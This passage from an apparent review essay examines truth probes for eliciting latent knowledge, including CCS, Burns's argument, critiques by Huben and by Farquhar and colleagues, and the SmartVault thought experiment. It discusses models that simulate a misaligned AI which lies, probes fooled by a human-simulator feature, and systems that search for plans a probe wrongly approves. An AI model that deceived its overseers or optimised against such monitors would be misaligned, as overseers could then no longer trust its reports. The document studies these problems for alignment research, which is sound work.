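The stated goals conflict when a model is mistaken. Suppose a model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A probe that meets the goal of Burns and colleagues should call this statement false, because it is false. A probe that meets the definition used by Mallen and colleagues should do the same, since that definition refers to the true state of the world. But a probe that meets the goal in Marks and Tegmark's introduction should report that the model believes the statement. The 2021 report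 avoided the conflict by counting an answer as a failure only if the model knew it was wrong.

Farquhar and colleagues use "knowledge" as shorthand for the information about the world that a model's weights encode. They do not require that this be belief, only that something in the weights explain the model's successful predictions. This resembles the 2021 report's search for a feature of the computation that accounts for good predictions.

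The other early papers were less closely connected to the problem. Li and colleagues mentioned latent knowledge when describing their steering method, and Levinstein and Herrmann named ELK among the programmes that a lie detector would help. Azaria and Mitchell aimed to flag sentences that are probably false, which requires good accuracy on ordinary text but no guarantee about questions humans cannot answer.

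### How earlier probes came under the name

Other researchers later described some of this work as "latent knowledge" research. In October 2023, Marks and Tegmark listed the probes of Azaria and Mitchell, Li and colleagues, and Burns and colleagues as approaches to the question of whether a model believes a statement, and cited the 2021 report for that question. Two months later, Farquhar and colleagues grouped Marks and Tegmark's probes with two of these earlier methods under supervised training of probes "to discover latent knowledge".

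EleutherAI also described CCS as a probing method for ELK. By 2025, Bao and colleagues presented truth probes in general as an approach to ELK. Grouping these papers together is reasonable because they share an aim, but it can mislead readers into assuming that the older probes were attempts at the 2021 problem and that their accuracy measures progress on it.

Wen and colleagues, who include Burns and Marks, later used a different word, describing their 2025 algorithm as eliciting "skills" from pretrained models. Skills are easier to test than knowledge, because testing a model on maths problems requires only the right answers, not a record of what the model believed.

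### A truth probe in the vault

The 2021 test applies directly to probes. Suppose the model that predicts the SmartVault's camera footage also takes text as input. After each scene, it processes "Is the diamond in the room? Yes" and then the same question followed by "No". A probe's output could depend on whether each answer is true, or on whether a person watching the camera would agree with it. In the table, each pair of numbers gives the probe's output for "Yes" and then for "No".

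| What happens | What the camera shows | Probe for truth | Probe for the viewer's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Diamond on pedestal | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| A thief hacks the camera and takes it | Diamond on pedestal | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Both probes are negation-consistent and fully confident in every row, so both have a CCS loss of zero, even when the thief has hacked the camera. Farquhar and colleagues proved this result for arbitrary features, and the human simulator is one such feature.

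Labels do not separate the two probes either, because people can label only scenes they understand, such as the first two. Statements joined by "and" or "or" would also fail to separate the probes, because the viewer's beliefs can follow the same logic.

The 2021 report had already expressed doubt that consistency checks would be enough. In a forum post about their paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues quote its remark that a bad reporter can play the "look consistent game". They conclude that researchers knew before CCS that consistency checks might help but would probably not solve the worst case. The viewer's belief is especially hard to distinguish from the truth with these checks because it is already consistent. A person who thinks the diamond is there also thinks it false that the diamond is gone.

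A linear probe is too simple to simulate a person, but it can read a simulation that the model has already built. Training on human text rewards a model for predicting what people will say, and representing a person's opinion about the diamond helps with that, whether or not the opinion is right. Burns guessed in 2022 that the truth-like features of current models corresponded, very roughly, only to what a human would say is true. If so, CCS was highly accurate on those models because it found a feature much like the human simulator and was tested on questions where people were right.

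The breaker can then easily complete the story. The model represents the viewer's belief along one prominent direction, but the theft in a more complicated form that no single direction captures. The model can interpret the question and contains the information that the diamond is gone, and the probe's answer is plainly wrong, so the story meets all the conditions of the 2021 report.

The imagined model reads text, while the original predictor only forecast video. A predictor that never processes a statement produces no activations for it, so a truth probe has no input. Burns gave MuZero as an example of this difficulty. The program learned to play board games at a superhuman level, but its concepts have no connection to language. Christiano replied that this worried him more than rival features did. He was particularly interested in whether such methods could work on Go-playing systems that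 had never trained on true sentences.

### Burns's argument that few features resemble truth

In December 2022, Burns explained why he expected a refined version of CCS to escape the human simulator. He was thinking of a future language model that knows things people do not, and he assumed that it would not actively try to obscure its representations. His argument runs as follows:

1. The model will represent whether a statement is true, even if no person knows the answer, or researchers can easily change its prompt or training so that it does.
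2. It will consistently represent only a small number of truth-like features.
3. A method like CCS can find all of them. Having found one, for example, it could look for another that also has a low loss but is not correlated with the first.
4. By the first premise, one of these features is the model's own belief.
5. A few bits of information are then enough to pick out that feature.
6. Researchers can get those bits without human labels.

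Burns supports the first premise with a thought experiment in which a prompt contains a series of questions too hard for any person, each followed by the correct answer. A good enough predictor should continue with correct answers if it has the information to do so. Representing whether the text so far has been true helps it do this, just as representing the mood of a review helps it predict the rest of the review. Burns put the probability of the premise at about 75 to 80 per cent, and most of that came from the possibility of adjusting the prompt or the training.

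For the second premise, Burns argued that it is useful for a model to estimate whether an answer is true and whether people would think so. Estimating what Bill Gates in particular would think about every question is of little use unless the prompt mentions him. Burns imagined that there would usually be two to eight features left to choose among, which takes one to three bits. He thought that even 1,024 features, or ten bits, would probably make little difference.

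The last premise matters most for the 2021 problem. Burns proposes using questions that only a superhuman model can answer to distinguish the model's belief from "what a human would say". A person should be unsure about these questions, so the human feature should be near 0.5, while the model's belief should be close to 0 or 1.

Burns's test can rule out the human feature on questions that people know they cannot answer, such as whether an unproved theorem is true. There the human feature gives 0.5 to both answers and has a CCS loss of 0.25, which counts against it. The test would not work for the hacked camera, because the viewer sees a diamond and is sure that it is there. The human feature gives 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no", so its loss is zero. The 2021 report was about people who have been fooled in this way.

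Burns also considers a model that represents what a misaligned AI would say. Researchers might find both this feature and the model's own belief without knowing which is which. The two would disagree exactly where the misaligned AI lies. Burns suggests that a simulated liar has to keep track of its lies, so the disagreements should be easier to predict from the liar's representations than from the honest ones. That difference should let researchers tell the two apart. He presents this as a rough sketch, and it depends on being able to separate the two sets of representations.

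Christiano commented publicly that he mostly agreed. He thought the first premise was more likely than not to hold, at least for some time past human level, and called testing it a priority. He doubted that the lack of labels was what made the approach promising. He wrote that if truth lies along a single direction, honest answers are much simpler than almost any of the cheating strategies in the 2021 report, and supervised training that favours simple probes should find them too. He thought the crux was whether "report the truth" is simpler to read from the model than "give the answer that minimises the loss". He did not find Burns's case on this point very convincing, and was much less clear about why a model that understands things people don't would represent sentences about them so simply.

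He was less concerned about rival features. A probe that calculates answers designed to look true would be far more complicated than a linear one, and he expected stricter consistency checks to exclude anything simpler. Later critics disagree. If the model has already worked out what a person believes, a probe can read those beliefs without any calculation, and stricter checks will not exclude them because a sensible person's beliefs are coherent.

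### Hundreds of possible viewpoints

The second premise drew the most criticism. Huben, in *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge* (2022), points out that GPT models are very good at playing roles, so they may capture much of the diversity of human opinion. There could then be hundreds of truth-like features instead of a few, such as the views of a superhuman anarcho-syndicalist and of a superhuman "banal liberal". These would agree on some questions and disagree on others in complicated ways, and the majority need not be right. Huben allows that the model's own knowledge might give a stronger signal than the rest, but wants an experiment that shows it.

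Huben also objected that an average accuracy of 71 per cent leaves 29 per cent of answers wrong, far too many for a question on which lives depend. He thought the comparison with the model's own answers might be unfair, because a prompt describing the model as an advanced AI that gives correct answers could have raised their accuracy. He also noted that the score measures agreement with the truth, so a method could do well on factual questions and still fail on "are you planning to kill us all", which has no answer key.

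Huben's most technical point is that the difference between "Yes" and "No" texts can survive the step meant to remove it. Suppose one number in the activations is 1 for "Yes" texts and −1 for "No" texts, except that the sign is wrong 1 per cent of the time. The mean for "Yes" texts is 0.98, and subtracting it leaves 0.02 for a normal "Yes" text and −1.98 for a flipped one. The corresponding values for "No" texts are −0.02 and 1.98. The sign still identifies the last word 99 per cent of the time, so a probe that multiplies this number by a very large weight would give nearly every "Yes" text 1 and nearly every "No" text 0. If the errors are independent, its average CCS loss is about 0.03, well below the 0.20 of a constant probe. Burns answered by email that in practice the method did not seem to find such features, and Huben accepted this.

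A reader of Burns's argument thought even hundreds of features was too low an estimate. Suppose a model stores three unrelated facts on three separate axes, with each fact at 1 and its negation at −1. The direction (1, 1, 1) labels all three facts as true. The direction (1, −1, 1) labels the second fact as false but still gives every statement the opposite score to its negation. There are 2³ = 8 such directions for three facts and 2ᵈ for d facts. The reader expected real models to be less tidy. More plausibly, they store beliefs in groups, such as those that Democrats accept and Republicans reject, and each way of combining the groups gives another truth-like direction.

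Another reader objected that a model cannot contain exponentially many features, because the number of its weights limits what it can compute. The two readers meant different things by "feature". The first counted any direction with a low CCS loss, even if the model never uses it, and CCS searches through all such directions.

Choosing among 2ᵈ directions takes d bits, so vectors of 4,096 numbers could require thousands of yes-no answers instead of Burns's ten. Thousands of labelled facts are not hard to collect, and the first reader thought the approach might still work. But people can only supply answers they know, so no number of labelled facts can distinguish the truth from what careful people believe unless some of the labels go beyond what those people could have worked out.

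Farquhar and colleagues extend the objection to non-human agents. A superintelligent system would probably have a detailed model of other superintelligent systems, and a misaligned one might well simulate an aligned one. A system might even represent a copy of itself that is wrong about the question being tested, because imagining that one is wrong is a useful way to reason. The copy's beliefs would match the system's own on every other question, so testing on those questions would not separate the two. Some features might also appear only with certain prompts, so a search could miss the model's own belief.

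They found it harder to produce evidence than to make the argument. In one experiment, reported only in the post, they wrote statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, and looked for signs that CCS had picked up those beliefs. The probes were inconsistent and inaccurate, which could mean that the hypothesis was wrong, the model (Chinchilla-70B) was too weak, or the code was faulty. Most of them still gave the hypothesis a probability of 90 to 95 per cent, and one gave it 75 per cent, so their confidence rests mainly on the conceptual argument.

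The remaining disagreement with Burns is about whether the model's own knowledge is among the features that CCS finds at all. Farquhar and colleagues say that they have seen no evidence of it, since a simulated person who agrees with the human raters would produce the same scores. Three results would change their minds about methods of this family:

- a demonstration that an agent stores its own knowledge differently from the knowledge it simulates;
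- a loss with a strong logical reason to single out the agent's own knowledge;
- an objective way to tell whether that knowledge is among the features found.

### Which critiques reach the human simulator

Most published criticism of truth probes concerns a weakness other than human simulation. One way to sort this criticism is to ask whether a probe that always reports what well-informed people believe would pass a given test. If it would, that test can't detect a human simulator.

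| Critique or test | Rival to truth | Relation to the 2021 problem |
|---|---|---|
| Levinstein and Herrmann's argument from common belief | What most people believe | Restates the human simulator as an argument |
| The Alice experiments of Farquhar and colleagues | What a character in the prompt believes | Restates it as an experiment, with a character as the human |
| The quirky models of Mallen and colleagues | What the model is about to answer | Keeps the two reporters but changes the rival |
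| Negation, new topics, longer sums, unfamiliar wording | Features of one topic or sentence form | Tests ordinary generalisation |
| Random probes and alternative losses | Luck, or the structure of the contrast pairs | Tests whether CCS works for the stated reason |
| Lie detection | Features of the training prompts or of one kind of lie | Leaves the worst case out |

The imaginary probe would pass the tests on negation and new topics, and it would pass those on longer sums if the people had time to count. Failing these tests still matters, because a probe that labels "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as true is useless even when no one has hacked a camera. But fixing the failure, as researchers did by adding negated statements to the training data, doesn't help a probe answer questions that people get wrong.

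In lie detection, too, the experimenters know the truth about the trivia question or the hidden behaviour, and they test whether a detector flags the model's contradictions of it. The difficulty is that the model conceals something, whereas in the SmartVault the camera fools the viewer without any concealment by the predictor.

Even the Alice experiments would not detect the imaginary probe, because Alice's opinion of a film review was random, and an informed person would ignore it and judge the review correctly. The experiments share the structure of the 2021 problem, since a probe can track somebody's belief and still satisfy the loss. But the evidence that this happens is weak, because the first Alice result has a simpler explanation.

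TruthfulQA comes closer to the worst-case problem, because many people are wrong about its questions. A probe that tracked popular belief would do badly on it, and the probes that Li and colleagues trained on it did fairly well. But the labels came from people who knew the correct answers, as the trusted operator's labels did in the 2021 game. A probe that predicted a careful fact-checker's answers would also do well on TruthfulQA, but it would fail on questions the fact-checker couldn't answer.

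A direct test needs cases where the measurements mislead everyone who relies on them but the experimenter knows what really happened. Mallen and colleagues describe one attempt, a 2023 benchmark on measurement tampering by Roger and others, who train models on stand-ins for an outcome and then evaluate probes trained only on examples where the stand-ins were accurate. The training examples match the first two rows of the vault table, and the test examples match the third. Mallen and colleagues note that the benchmark, unlike their own work, does not train knowledge of the true outcome into the models, so it is less like supervising a model known to be capable.

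### The case for average-case evidence

An average-case method has to work on the models and questions that people are likely to meet, even if a critic can imagine cases where it fails. Failing the worst-case standard is only weak evidence that a method can't do this, because the standard counts failures regardless of how likely they are. Christiano accepted this point about his own method. He wrote that every approach in Burns's argument would fail only if things happened that seem "kind of crazy", and that attending to such failures was a subtle choice of method. He thought it was also reasonable to leave them until they arise.

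Burns argued that real models have helpful structure that a worst-case analysis must ignore. Many useful features lie along directions in a model's activation space, and he expected this to hold for the first superhuman language models as well. He also argued that an unsupervised method treats questions within and beyond human reach in the same way, so success on the first is some evidence about the second. Training with human labels lacks this advantage because people cannot reliably label questions beyond their reach. Christiano objected, as Burns had already acknowledged, that language models learn from text written at human level. The features that work on today's questions may therefore be human opinions, which stop being right on the same questions that people cannot label.

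Mallen and colleagues add that a probe can be useful without being more accurate than other sources, if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a model's answers and a probe are each wrong on 20 per cent of yes-no questions, independently of each other. They agree on 68 per cent of questions and are both wrong on 4 per cent, so the error rate where they agree is about 6 per cent. A person can check the remaining 32 per cent. If the two always made the same mistakes, the error rate where they agree would stay at 20 per cent. For the same reason, a human simulator can't help a person correct her mistakes, because it makes the same ones.

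They also describe a realistic use for a probe. A company trains a model to write complex code, but some of the training examples contain security flaws, and the model learns to write flawed code when a prompt resembles them. The company could train a probe on simple code that it is sure about, then use the probe to flag flaws in harder code. There is no adversary in this case, and a modest improvement in detection is worth having. Farquhar and colleagues accept that supervised probes are probably feasible in many average-case settings, and name Azaria and Mitchell's as a good place to start. They are more pessimistic about methods based on consistency. They give a probability above 95 per cent that CCS will not directly help to align AI systems, and 70 per cent that the wider family of unsupervised consistency methods will not.

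Average-case evidence stops being reliable when a system searches for answers that the probe will approve. Suppose a probe wrongly approves 1 per cent of plans in which a thief takes the diamond. It would catch one such plan picked at random 99 per cent of the time, but a system that searches through 100,000 of them will find about 1,000 that the probe approves, and may choose one of these because it looks best on camera. Training a model against the probe's output creates the same pressure. When a reader made this objection, Burns agreed that his proposal, as it stood, would not withstand such optimisation. He still thought the smaller problem worth solving, because an accurate reading of a superhuman model's beliefs would be valuable even if nobody could safely train against it, and could help researchers develop something more robust.
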